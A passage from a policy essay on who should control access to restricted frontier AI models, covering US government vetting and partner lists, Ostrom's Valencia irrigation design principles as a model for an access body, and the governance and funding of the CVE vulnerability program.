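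The evidence mostly supports CNBC's account. The June order gives the government a role in choosing partners, and Anthropic could not restore anyone's access to Mythos 5 until officials agreed. In October the company began reviewing every application for its top tier together with the government. The White House has a stronger case if it means only that no statute requires approval. A company could refuse, but it would know that the Commerce Department had recently shut down a rival's newest models with a single letter.

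CNBC's report also contains a weaker claim, from one anonymous source, that Gold Eagle would approve access. Some later coverage treated this as settled. For example, the summary at the top of Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, describes the decision as moving to the government through Gold Eagle. The order's paragraph on the clearinghouse and the White House's launch text both describe scanning, checking and patching, and neither mentions choosing who gets a model. The government therefore has at least three instruments, only two of which clearly affect who may use a model.

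| Instrument | What it governs | Who is in charge | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Reports of software flaws and their repair | Treasury, with security agencies | Voluntary |
| Review framework under the June order | Testing before release and the choice of early partners | Several agencies; the NSA director decides which models count | Voluntary on paper |
| Export controls | Use of a model by foreigners | Commerce Department | Binding |

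Gold Eagle has a public launch text, named managers and a known purpose, but the partner list has none of these. Confusing the two would make the government look more open than it is.

### A rulebook few have read

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the review framework. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework.

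Outsiders know about the rulebook only from people who attended the briefing or spoke to those who did. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the rulebook covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose a national-security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined state of the art or national-security risk. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and a mixed group of officials, rather than a single agency, will review them. During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments that log access in detail, and a company may have to limit its own employees' use of them.

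Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review was never likely to reach them. The exemption spares smaller American developers some paperwork, but some still dislike it because they fear that customers will prefer closed products that seem to have government approval. A few do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

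In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the administration had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its preview. By then a place on the partner list was one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

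### The British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested American models before release for some time, and its findings are one of the few outside checks on companies' claims about their safeguards. The June ban cut off British users along with everyone else. The British government asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

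The dispute resumed in September, this time over testing. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, though it had given the model to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first such omission for an Anthropic model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said it might be a one-off decision, since AISI had just tested OpenAI's Astra.

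Later that month it looked more like a policy. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new models before the British did, "because they're American companies". Then on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request to hold models back. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer line on international safety work. The tests seem to have resumed, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December, includes results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

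The dispute ended well for Britain, but AISI lost and regained its access through private requests between Washington and two companies. A tester that can lose access this way has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, even if nobody threatens it.

### Why a state might be the right chooser

A government knows things that companies do not about which foreign hackers are active and which networks they are probing, and it cannot safely share all of that with the company staff who decide on access. A utility that looks unimportant to Anthropic may supply a naval base. Keeping the NSA's benchmark secret also makes sense, since a hostile developer could use a public threshold to see exactly how its own models compare. The Congressional Research Service adds that an early look at models may help officials spot vulnerabilities or routes to abuse sooner.

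Governments can also bind everyone under their jurisdiction. If one company restricts a dangerous model and its competitor does not, the careful company loses customers and the public gains little. Anthropic asked for laws that apply equally to all frontier developers, and for a "durable, transparent process" that tells defenders what access they can expect. An OpenAI executive told Politico that no single laboratory should decide alone. Just Security is suspicious of this support, because a company that shares the decision with the state can gain legitimacy from the state and keep competitors out. That may be so, but a rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons.

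An elected government is also accountable. It already has a mandate to weigh its citizens' risks against one another. Voters can remove it if it does so badly, and Congress can summon officials to explain their decisions.

The American arrangement has weakened this last argument most. Voters can punish a government only for what they can see, and they cannot see the framework or the partner list. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills on frontier AI, argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Secrecy about the NSA's benchmark is defensible, but it does not justify hiding the test for admitting a hospital, whose customers and regulators already know most of the relevant facts.

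### What a published rule with appeals would fix

How much of the criticism would remain if the government published its criteria for partners, gave reasons for each refusal and let an independent panel reverse its decisions?

Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system", in remarks PYMNTS relayed from Politico. A written test would resolve most of the complaint about vague criteria, because applicants could at least see what they lacked. An appeal would have to move about as fast as the June talks, in which Anthropic got partial relief in 14 days and full relief in 18. The appeal panel might also have to hear classified evidence in private, as courts sometimes do.

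Publishing the criteria for access would shrink the advantage of large incumbents but not eliminate it. The law firm A&O Shearman noticed that the order had no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the agencies early, according to Just Security. A national bank can easily do so, but a rural hospital probably has nobody in Washington to make the call. Publication would make such contacts much less valuable, but it would not help if the leading developers wrote the criteria. The order says only that agencies will design the framework "with AI developers". Smaller firms and organisations seeking access would need a chance to comment on a draft, which ordinary federal rulemaking usually provides.

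The strongest reason to allow appeals is the fear that a government will use access to punish companies it dislikes. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the June ban fell on Anthropic, some observers suspected a connection. The evidence is mixed, because the government also restrained OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, and it restored Anthropic's models within three weeks. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an attack on the arrangement by the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

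The think tank worries that secrecy would let officials admit the Republican National Committee to the partner list before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart without anyone outside knowing. Published reasons and an independent panel would make that far harder, but they would not be enough if the Commerce Department could still restrict a model by private letter. The think tank therefore wants disclosure and judicial review to cover any restriction on a model, whatever legal power the government uses.

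A published rule would do little to answer the charge that the arrangement is not really voluntary, and might only make the compulsion official. Critics from several political directions make this charge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, argued that the order had really created an involuntary licensing regime, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute said much the same of the August framework. Open compulsion would still be better in one respect, because a company can contest a formal refusal, whereas one that "agrees" to a request has waived its complaint. But an executive order cannot create a licensing system without statutory authority, and this order cites no statute.

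Congress could enact that statute, but by 4 December it had passed none of its three main proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

Foreign defenders would gain least from a published American rule. The rule could name allied agencies as eligible and let them appeal. That would be a real gain for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which can now only wait. But the United States would write the rule, appoint the panel and be free to abolish both. Chatham House reports that the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme of their own, and warns that it would deepen fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

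## Farmers sharing water: Ostrom's design principles

A company or government that picks partners for a restricted model does not belong to the group it chooses from. People who need a scarce good can also ration it among themselves, though many scholars once doubted that such arrangements could last. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it unless something forces them to hold back. The usual proposed remedies were private ownership and state control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long shared resources without either, and she shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for such work. One of her cases was the farmers around Valencia, Spain.

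### How Valencia shares its river

Most farms around Valencia are smaller than a hectare, and they get too little rain to grow much without the Turia River. Weirs split the river among eight main canals, and the farmers along the canals form communities to run them. *Governing the commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes how 84 irrigators from two canals met at a monastery on 29 May 1435 and agreed who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Many of the customs predated the meeting.

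The right to water comes with the land, in proportion to its size. When the river is low, as it usually is, farmers take turns from the head of the canal to its tail. Each farmer in turn opens the gate and takes as much water as the crops need, provided none is wasted. Anyone who misses a turn waits for the next round. If the water moves on to another canal before everyone has had a turn, the next round starts at the field where the last one stopped. In years of abundance, farmers take water whenever the canal has any. In a severe drought, the farms whose crops need water most go first, and canal officials increasingly decide how long each farmer may irrigate.

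Each community elects a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on the canal and who hires guards to patrol it. A farmer with a complaint against a neighbour, a guard or a syndic can take it to the water court, which has met outside the cathedral on Thursdays for centuries. The syndics are the judges, but the one whose canal is involved steps aside. They question the parties in front of onlookers, without lawyers, and decide on the spot.

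The best old evidence on compliance comes from nearby Castellón, which had a very similar system and whose books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. About 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all, and the books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. Even if the guards caught only one theft in four, the true rate was about 3 per cent.

Trawick, Ortega-Reig and Palau-Salvador (2014), in *Encounters with the moral economy of water*, found that theft in Valencia itself is still rare. They cite a count of the water court's records from 1945 to 2002, which found an average of 15.6 fines a year for theft against more than 90,000 opportunities, or fewer than two in 10,000. The article prints this rate as two in a million, apparently after mistaking a fraction for a percentage. The fines count only the thefts that the court punished, but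 94 per cent of the 113 people interviewed also thought theft was low or lower.

### The eight principles

Ostrom found no single set of rules that all the long-lived communities shared. Valencia rations water by turns, while Alicante, further down the coast, auctions it by the hour. She instead identified more general conditions, which she called design principles.

1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. In Valencia, land that farmers already irrigated before the Christian conquest of 1238 has full rights, and some other land may have only surplus water.
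2. **Rules that fit.** Limits on use suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more. Valencia long had no reservoir, so an auction of stored water would have made no sense there. Fees rise with the area a farmer irrigates.
3. **Collective choice.** Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them. Valencia's farmers meet every two or three years to elect their officials, and the communities can revise their own rules.
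4. **Monitoring.** The people who watch the users are users themselves or answer to them. The guards answer to a syndic, who can lose the post if they share water unfairly.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start low and rise with the gravity and context of the offence. Castellón's fines were a few pennies at most, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year offended only once.
6. **Quick, cheap settlement of disputes.** The Thursday court does this.
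7. **Freedom to organise.** Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Spanish law now recognises that right for irrigators.
8. **Nested layers.** In larger systems, small groups handle local matters and join together for shared ones. Each canal community manages its own fields, and the syndics decide together when to declare a shortage.

The principles work by supporting one another. Ostrom thinks a farmer will follow the rules as long as most others do, and so needs to know whether they do. Taking turns lets farmers see this with little extra effort. The next farmer in line waits beside the gate, eager to start, which discourages the current one from running over. The farmer who is irrigating makes sure the next one does not start early. If someone does cheat, a small fine and some embarrassment are usually enough punishment, and everybody learns that cheats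 get caught.

### Testing the principles

Ostrom called her list of principles "still quite speculative". Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 later studies relevant to it and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average score was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies had a median score of 2, so a good deal of the criticism did not come from fieldwork.

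They also coded 77 cases, recording whether the community had managed its resource well over the long term and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles in two because a community may meet only one part, for example by having guards who do not answer to it. A case supports a principle if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. Accountable monitors had the strongest support, with 35 cases for and 3 against. Proportion between what users take and what they contribute came second, with 20 for and 2 against. Nested layers did worst, with 34 for and 17 against, and narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

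Some of the weaker principles may be necessary but not sufficient. Of 31 successful communities, 28 had a government that left them free to organise, but so did 13 of the 20 that failed. By contrast, 27 of 29 successful communities had accountable monitors, as did one of nine that failed. The monitoring comparison covers only half the cases, because the other studies did not give enough information. Causation can also run the other way. Cox and colleagues mention an Indian study in which forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble.

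Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, studied how the principles combine. They recoded 69 of the same cases and applied a stricter test of success, which ruled out conflict and distrust among users as well as damage to the resource. The 39 communities that passed had an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles and half-principles, compared with 4.3 for the rest.

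The researchers then used qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each case as a combination of conditions and searches for the combinations that go with success. No single principle was enough. Successes differed from failures most clearly in whether the rules fitted local conditions and whether contributions matched benefits. Graduated sanctions improved the odds further. Only 27 cases had complete data. For the rest, Baggio and colleagues ran the analysis once with every gap counted as absence and once with every gap counted as presence. The combinations linked to success changed between the two runs, so their exact make-up is not very reliable. The broader finding that no single principle was enough held up, which weighs against borrowing two or three convenient principles and leaving out the rest.

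### Survivors, power and scale

Ostrom chose her long-lived cases because they had endured. They are a weak basis for explaining endurance, since communities that collapsed may have had the same features. Later in the book she turned to cases that lacked some of the principles, and in *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) she stressed that many communities fail to prevent overuse. The review by Cox and colleagues answers the objection better because it includes dozens of failures. But neither Ostrom's response nor the review shows that a long-lived arrangement is fair.

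Historians dispute how fair Valencia's canal communities were. Ostrom relied on historians who described them as democratic. *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este* (2011), an article in a Spanish journal of agrarian history, reports that most Spanish specialists disagree, and concludes that some of the eight principles were at times missing from the irrigated plains Ostrom studied. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) also argues that the classic accounts need updating to reflect research since the 1980s.

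Ostrom's own book contains an awkward example from Alicante, where a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly and 3.6 to sit on the executive commission. But 63 per cent of the farms were smaller than one hectare, so most small farmers probably had no say in rules they had to obey. Cox and colleagues report the same worry from studies in other countries, where a village may have an assembly on paper but powerful families or officials control it.

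Trawick and colleagues went to Valencia partly to check whether the official rules matched practice. Ninety-six per cent of the people they interviewed agreed that water reaches everyone in a community equally often. That is reassuring, although over two-fifths of the sample were current or former syndics or guards. The farmers had sharper complaints about private wells, which lie outside the old communal rules. Well societies charge non-members up to twice the members' price, and two communities have no private wells at all.

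Other critics doubt that lessons from villages apply to anything larger. McGinnis and Ostrom (1996), in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, replied that many local and global problems are similar in substance and share the same underlying logic. They added that an international regime is unlikely to last if it undermines local cooperation.

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, worked through the list for global resources and for the risks of new technologies. He rejected only the first principle, because nobody can draw a boundary around the users of the climate. He thought the second might apply and accepted the other six, each with difficulties. He also added four of his own:

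- invest in science
- connect scientific analysis with broad public deliberation
- plan for rules to change
- use several kinds of institution at once

Stern's one rejection, of the principle of clear boundaries, does not apply to AI access, because a developer can easily deny it. An access body could draw its boundary more sharply than any community sharing a canal, at least until open-weight models catch up.

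### From canals to model access

The table restates each principle for a body that decides who may use restricted defensive models. The middle column gives the number of cases in the review by Cox and colleagues for and against each principle.

| Principle | For–against | Version for an access body |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Users 53–10; resource 29–13 | A published eligibility test and a list of the models it covers |
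| Rules that fit | Local fit 25–5; proportion 20–2 | Admissions slow when maintainers fall behind on repairs; heavy users pay more towards repairs |
| Collective choice | 36–13 | Members and the people who depend on them vote on the test |
| Monitoring | Monitors exist 50–13; they answer to users 35–3 | Auditors inspect usage records and answer to the body |
| Graduated sanctions | 25–11 | Warning, smaller quota, suspension, expulsion |
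| Settlement of disputes | 32–10 | Appeals within days, with no judge who competes with the applicant |
| Freedom to organise | 35–16 | Governments overrule the body only on grounds they have published |
| Nested layers | 34–17 | Hospitals, utilities and maintainers vet their own applicants; a central board divides places among the groups |

Proportion is the easiest of these principles to get wrong. The obvious rule, charging members for each report because it lengthens the maintainers' queue, would discourage reporting. A levy on model use would raise the money without discouraging reports, and the body could spend it on people who check and repair flaws.

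### Where the translation fails

Nobody in Valencia owns the river. If one farmer did, the others could meet every Thursday and still have no power over the water. AI developers own their models, so an access body would need a contract or a law to make its decisions binding.

Alicante suggests a partial solution. Its farmers built a dam in 1594 that doubled the usable water, and the landowners who paid for it received the rights to the new supply. An access body could similarly buy a large block of model use in advance and divide it among its members, so that it owned something worth rationing. It would still need the developer's consent to relax the safeguards, and at present no payment guarantees that.

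Ostrom's farmers also had a reason for restraint that members of an access body would lack. A farmer who stole water harmed neighbours who could do the same in return. Michael Taylor and Sara Singleton, whose argument Cox and colleagues discuss, thought this mutual vulnerability explained Ostrom's successes better than her principles did. But in an access programme, outsiders bear much of the risk. Stern describes the same problem with global resources, where the biggest users often lose least from the damage.

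If members alone wrote the admission test, two security firms could vote to exclude a third, and its customers would have no say. Valencia's history gives some idea of when insiders let others in. Several irrigation communities there gave full rights to land that had been entitled only to surplus water. Moncada, the largest, had 3,810 hectares of such land in 1965 and none by 2009. The change seems to have come after dams steadied the river. Members of an access body might likewise be most generous once computing power is plentiful, when a place is worth least. To prevent this, the body would have to give votes to people who do not use the model, which goes beyond Ostrom's third principle, since that is mainly about users.

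Monitoring is harder still. A farmer can watch a neighbour's gate, but a bank cannot be allowed to read a rival's exchanges with a model, because they may describe unfixed flaws. Auditors could inspect the records for all members, and the body could dismiss them for doing the job badly. This would preserve accountability, the best-supported part of the fourth principle. But members would no longer see for themselves that others were complying, and Ostrom thinks people follow the rules when they know that others do. Regular figures on breaches and penalties would give members some of that assurance, if they trusted the auditors.

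Graduated sanctions depend on a community being able to survive a first offence. A farmer who takes water out of turn does the neighbours little harm, but a member who passes a model's access keys to a criminal group may do harm that no later penalty can repair. Ostrom recognised such cases. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, a single broken dike could have done so much damage that all the adult men, including the guards, patrolled the dikes together every night.

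An access body would need both approaches. A warning is enough for late paperwork or an exceeded quota. If an account may have fallen into the wrong hands, the body should cut it off immediately and hear the member's case afterwards. It should still be lenient if the member reported the problem promptly. A hospital that expects to be expelled for reporting a stolen password has a strong reason to hide the theft, and the delay could be more dangerous than the original mistake.

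Valencia's farmers also expected their children to inherit the plots their families had worked for generations, so it was worth putting up with a bad year to keep the system going. A developer's head start over open-weight models lasts only about half a year. If the developer has room for 50 organisations at once and 300 qualify, four-week turns would take 24 weeks to serve them all. A farmer at the tail of a canal waits a week or two and then gets water as good as anyone else's, but the last 50 organisations would get the model shortly before attackers had one as capable. Valencia's rule for interrupted rounds would help a little, since the next model could go first to those who came last this time.

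An old community can act fast if it has agreed in advance what to do. In 2006, during the worst drought in fifty years, the state water authority told Valencia's communities to halve their consumption. They adapted a traditional drought procedure and stretched the watering cycle from one week to two. Moncada took the whole river for the first week, and the other communities shared it for the second. Moncada also limited its orange groves, which tolerate dry spells, to one watering every 45 days, without holding a vote. An access body could likewise decide, before the next model arrives, who goes first in a severe shortage and what evidence would trigger that order. Stern also advises planning for change. Unlike Valencia's communities, though, the body would have to write its first rules without centuries of trial and error to draw on.

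Ostrom's seventh principle is that the state should let users make their own rules. She warns that local rules rarely survive if officials believe only they may make them, because anyone who dislikes a rule can appeal to those officials. No government is likely to give an access body that much freedom while the models could help a hostile state break into power grids. The American export ban in June was a sign of how readily a state will intervene.

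Valencia's farming communities have kept much of their independence, although the water authority controls the dams. In 2006 the authority decided how much less water the farmers would use, and the communities decided how to share the loss. A government could likewise decide which models need restriction and how many organisations may have them, then let an access body choose the members. Washington has so far gone further by helping to choose the partners.

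## The CVE program: a shared body with one funder

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program has kept the world's main catalogue of software flaws since 1999. Hundreds of organisations write its entries, mostly at their own expense, but one US government agency pays for the centre that coordinates them. In April 2025 the program came within a day of losing that funding. Valencia's canal communities don't face the same risk, because their farmers hire the guards and pay the fees themselves.

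### One name for each flaw

In the 1990s every security company named flaws in its own way. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) repeats an example from the 1999 paper that introduced CVE. A flaw discovered in 1991 let intruders reach shared files by guessing the codes that identified them. One database listed it as "nfs-guess", a scanning tool used the name "NFS file handle guessing check", and a public advisory grouped it with other flaws under a title about patches. Anyone who received all three warnings had to study the descriptions to see that they described the same flaw.

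CVE gives each flaw one public identifier so that people can tell which flaw they are discussing. Each identifier has a short record that names the affected product, describes the flaw and links to further information. Scanning tools compare these records with the software an organisation runs, so its staff know which machines need attention. Unlike Gold Eagle, the program does not repair flaws.

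A common name for a vulnerability is useful only if everyone uses it, so people most fear that CVE will split into rival catalogues. Nearly every party to the disputes over the program claims to be preventing this.

### Growth by delegation

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, helped found the program, and its staff at first did almost all the numbering. By 2016 they could not keep up. The CVE Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that several members of the program's Board later set up, describes delays that frustrated software makers, open-source projects and users. The Board, until then an advisory council that rarely did much, took on a larger role and designed a system in which other organisations would do most of the work.

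These organisations are the CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Each has a defined area in which it decides whether a reported problem is a real flaw, gives it a number and writes the record. Most are software companies that cover their own products, and others are open-source projects, national response teams or security researchers. A few CNAs, called roots, recruit and supervise others. In October 2025 there were seven, including Google, Red Hat and Japan's national response centre. MITRE and CISA, the agency that pays for the program, oversee the roots, and each is in charge of its own branch.

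The program had 23 CNAs in 2016 and 453, from 40 countries, in April 2025. By August 2026 it had more than 530, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). CNAs do most of the work. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reports that US taxpayers paid for about 2,264 new records in the six months to mid-September 2025, fewer than one in ten of the total. At that pace, MITRE and CISA would need about 21 years to write the 96,000 records forecast for 2026 in O'Flaherty (2026), *CISA's CVE program shake-up*. They could work faster if they had to, but almost certainly not twenty times faster.

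One drawback of delegation is that a company often decides whether a complaint about its own product counts as a flaw. The minutes of the CVE Board (2026) for 7 January describe one such dispute without naming the parties. A vendor did not regard the problem a researcher reported as a vulnerability. A second CNA agreed with the researcher and contacted MITRE, which put the two CNAs in touch by email. The second CNA eventually published the record itself.

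So a kind of appeal exists, and it worked in this case, but it is easy to stall. CNAs are expected to assign a number within 72 hours of deciding that a flaw is real, but a reluctant vendor can delay that decision.

### Who holds which power

| Body | What it does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Pays for the program and supervises one branch of CNAs | Writes few records, so it depends on volunteers |
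| MITRE | Runs the website and database, admits and manages CNAs, has the final say on operations | Works under a contract with CISA |
| CVE Board | Debates strategy and votes on rules | Has no legal standing and cannot compel MITRE |
| CNAs | Judge reports, assign numbers, write records | Must follow the program's rules and can lose their status |

Leiserson and colleagues conclude that the Board can only recommend changes, although MITRE, which created it, describes it as responsible for the program's direction, governance and rules. Full members serve without fixed terms or re-election, and several have served since 1999.

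Of the 24 Board members listed in September 2026, four worked for US agencies and at least eight for technology suppliers such as Microsoft, Broadcom and CrowdStrike. None represented another government, and the list includes no hospital, utility or bank. Yet Leiserson and colleagues argue that the people who use the records gain the most from them. The Board opened separate forums for users and researchers in July 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CVE Program Launches Two New Forums to Enhance CVE Utilization*, but these forums do not give them a vote on the Board.

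Several basic facts about the program are not public. Leiserson and colleagues could not establish its annual budget, the status of its intellectual property, or how much discretion it uses when organisations ask to become CNAs. A body that rationed something valuable would soon have to make clear how much discretion it had over who received it.

### Two days in April 2025

On Tuesday 15 April a MITRE vice-president, Yosry Barsoum, warned the Board in writing that the program's contract would expire the next day and that the government did not seem to intend to renew it. MITRE said that if the contract lapsed, the program would add no new records and its website would eventually go offline, although the old records would remain on the code-sharing site GitHub. Board members had not known about the problem. Katie Noble, a member who works for Intel, later explained that they had no part in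 the contract between MITRE and the government.

That evening CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, to 16 March 2026, and confirmed the extension publicly on Wednesday morning. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* puts the contract at $57.8 million, though that sum also covers related work, such as a catalogue of common coding mistakes.

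Before the extension became public, several Board members announced the CVE Foundation. A group of them had spent a year planning to move CVE to an independent nonprofit that governments, charities and companies would fund together, with an endowment to cover years when funding fell short.

MITRE runs the CVE program through a federally funded research centre, which only the US government can fund. The Foundation argued that other funders could do little to help under this arrangement. It pointed to ICANN, which manages internet names, as a body that had ended the same dependence on the US government.

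There is little sign that anyone had decided to abolish CVE, although the letter alarmed people as if someone had. Leiserson and colleagues blame administrative delays, at a time when a new secretary was slowing contracts across the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA. A sole funder can therefore endanger a program through delay, without any intent to harm it.

### CISA's claim to lead

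On 10 September 2025 CISA published a two-page vision for the program (CISA, 2025). In an accompanying blog post, *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Nick Andersen, the agency's head of cybersecurity, said that the future of CVE "belongs to CISA". He warned that fragmentation, privatisation or "industry capture" would put American lives at risk.

CISA feared that the CVE program could be captured, meaning steered away from its purpose towards the interests of a group it serves. When a software company discloses a flaw, it helps customers protect themselves but may embarrass itself and lose sales. If companies paid for the catalogue, they might press it to let them disclose less. CISA also thought other kinds of steward could be unstable and vulnerable to "contribution-driven influence". In its view, a government should be responsible for the catalogue, as governments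 already are for the safety of cars, aircraft and medicines.

Vendors judge reports about their own products, and this conflict of interest persists even though CISA leads the program and the government funds it entirely. An independent steward with strict rules might oversee vendors better or worse than CISA does, and the source of funding doesn't determine which. It is also odd to object that contributors could influence the alternatives when CISA is the current program's only financial contributor. The comparison with cars fails as well, because a car regulator can order a recall, while CISA cannot make a Japanese software company file a CVE record.

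The Board discussed the vision a week later. According to the minutes (CVE Board, 2025), a member objected that the paper called the Board advisory. CISA's representative repeated the promise to fund the program, and both sides agreed at the end that they had similar goals. Members who spoke anonymously to The Record were much blunter, denying that CISA had ever been the program's steward. They said the US government was one of about 470 contributors and did not set the program's strategy. They had asked for the terms of the MITRE contract and received no answer.

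The CVE Foundation publicly claimed that CISA's vision supported its own. That was a generous reading, since Andersen had just rejected any other stewardship model. But CISA did promise to seek more seats for foreign governments, researchers, open-source developers and users of the data, and to consider other sources of funding.

### A contract the Board could not read

When the Board met on 7 January 2026, a member again asked to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and MITRE again said it could not provide it. Two weeks later the Board learned that there would be no funding gap in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that CVE seemed to have moved to a protected line in the agency's budget. Pete Allor, a Board member and co-founder of the Foundation, said CVE had previously competed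 for leftover money.

A source close to the program called the result "a mystery contract with a mystery number". MITRE refused to share the document, citing legal protections, and a Freedom of Information Act request had gone unanswered. Allor welcomed the money but argued that a program run for the public good should say how it measures that good.

Secure funding ended the emergency and removed much of the pressure for reform. The Foundation began to reconsider its plans, and Allor suggested that working with the existing program might be easier than replacing it. Noble was less satisfied. At a conference in March, she said that the Board had voted on the program's direction for years, only to learn that it was "simply an advisory panel" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). She saw little difference from the previous April because the money still came solely from Washington.

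Congress might make CISA's role in the CVE program permanent. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan in June to write that role into the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the program adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A statute would protect CVE from another forgotten renewal, but it would also make the single sponsor harder to replace. Much of the present goodwill may also depend on individuals. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who oversaw CISA's work on CVE and often spoke for it, was leaving the agency by late October.

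### Europe's hedge

The EU agency ENISA runs a vulnerability database that it announced in May 2025. A 2022 EU directive had already required the database, though the timing of the announcement made it look like a response to the April crisis. The database indexes vulnerabilities by CVE number and adds further information. ENISA takes part in CVE but has no seat on the Board, and it told CSO Online that it could not see how the program was funded.

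Some Europeans want to rely less on an American contract. CSO Online reported early talks about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires companies to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, so that it refers to an identifier managed by ENISA. But in August Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, ENISA's senior official for vulnerabilities, told a conference that the EU's database did not duplicate CVE and that he did not expect another model to replace it.

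A Luxembourg response centre has gone further with GCVE, a system in which independent bodies issue numbers without a central authority, so no lapsed contract could stop it. But Leiserson and colleagues point out that nobody would be well placed to settle conflicts or remove duplicates, so defenders could again end up with several names for one flaw.

Foreign governments have probably gained more from being able to leave than they could have from any seat. Allor said that at least three countries outside the EU, and some inside it, had complained, and that CISA had heard them "loudly".

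### AI companies as numbering authorities

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Cerkovnik said that AI companies should have a bigger role in CVE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By August the program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status. OpenAI already had a process for assigning numbers to flaws in its own products. The new status lets both companies number flaws that their models find in other people's software.

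The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms of a six-month trial that ends with a formal review. The AI companies must provide reproducible evidence, and a person must validate each finding. The companies may not assign CVE numbers to flaws in a product whose supplier is itself a CNA. Other suppliers can choose a CNA, and if none has issued a number after 72 hours, the AI company may do so. The companies should offer a fix where they can, unless the maintainer has said they don't want proposed fixes.

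Three days is a short time for a volunteer who may be on holiday, though a separate requirement that the companies warn maintainers before disclosing a flaw partly makes up for this. The CVE Board (2026) still heard concerns about scope, duplicate findings and credit, and on 19 August it asked a small group to review them. The companies gained no formal power over the program. According to the CVE Board's (2026) minutes for 5 August, the pilot does not change who is responsible for governance.

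### Warning, retraining, removal

AI has also made ordinary CNAs busier. GitHub had published more than 7,000 identifiers by August 2026, probably a record for one year. Some CNAs have begun putting several flaws into one record to save time, and one CNA told the program that rising volumes and efficiency justified this.

Bundling several flaws into one record undermines the purpose of numbering them. Suppose one record covers five flaws and criminals start to exploit one of them. A defender who reads a warning about that record cannot tell which flaw is under attack. A company that has blocked attacks on one of the flaws may wrongly mark the whole record as resolved.

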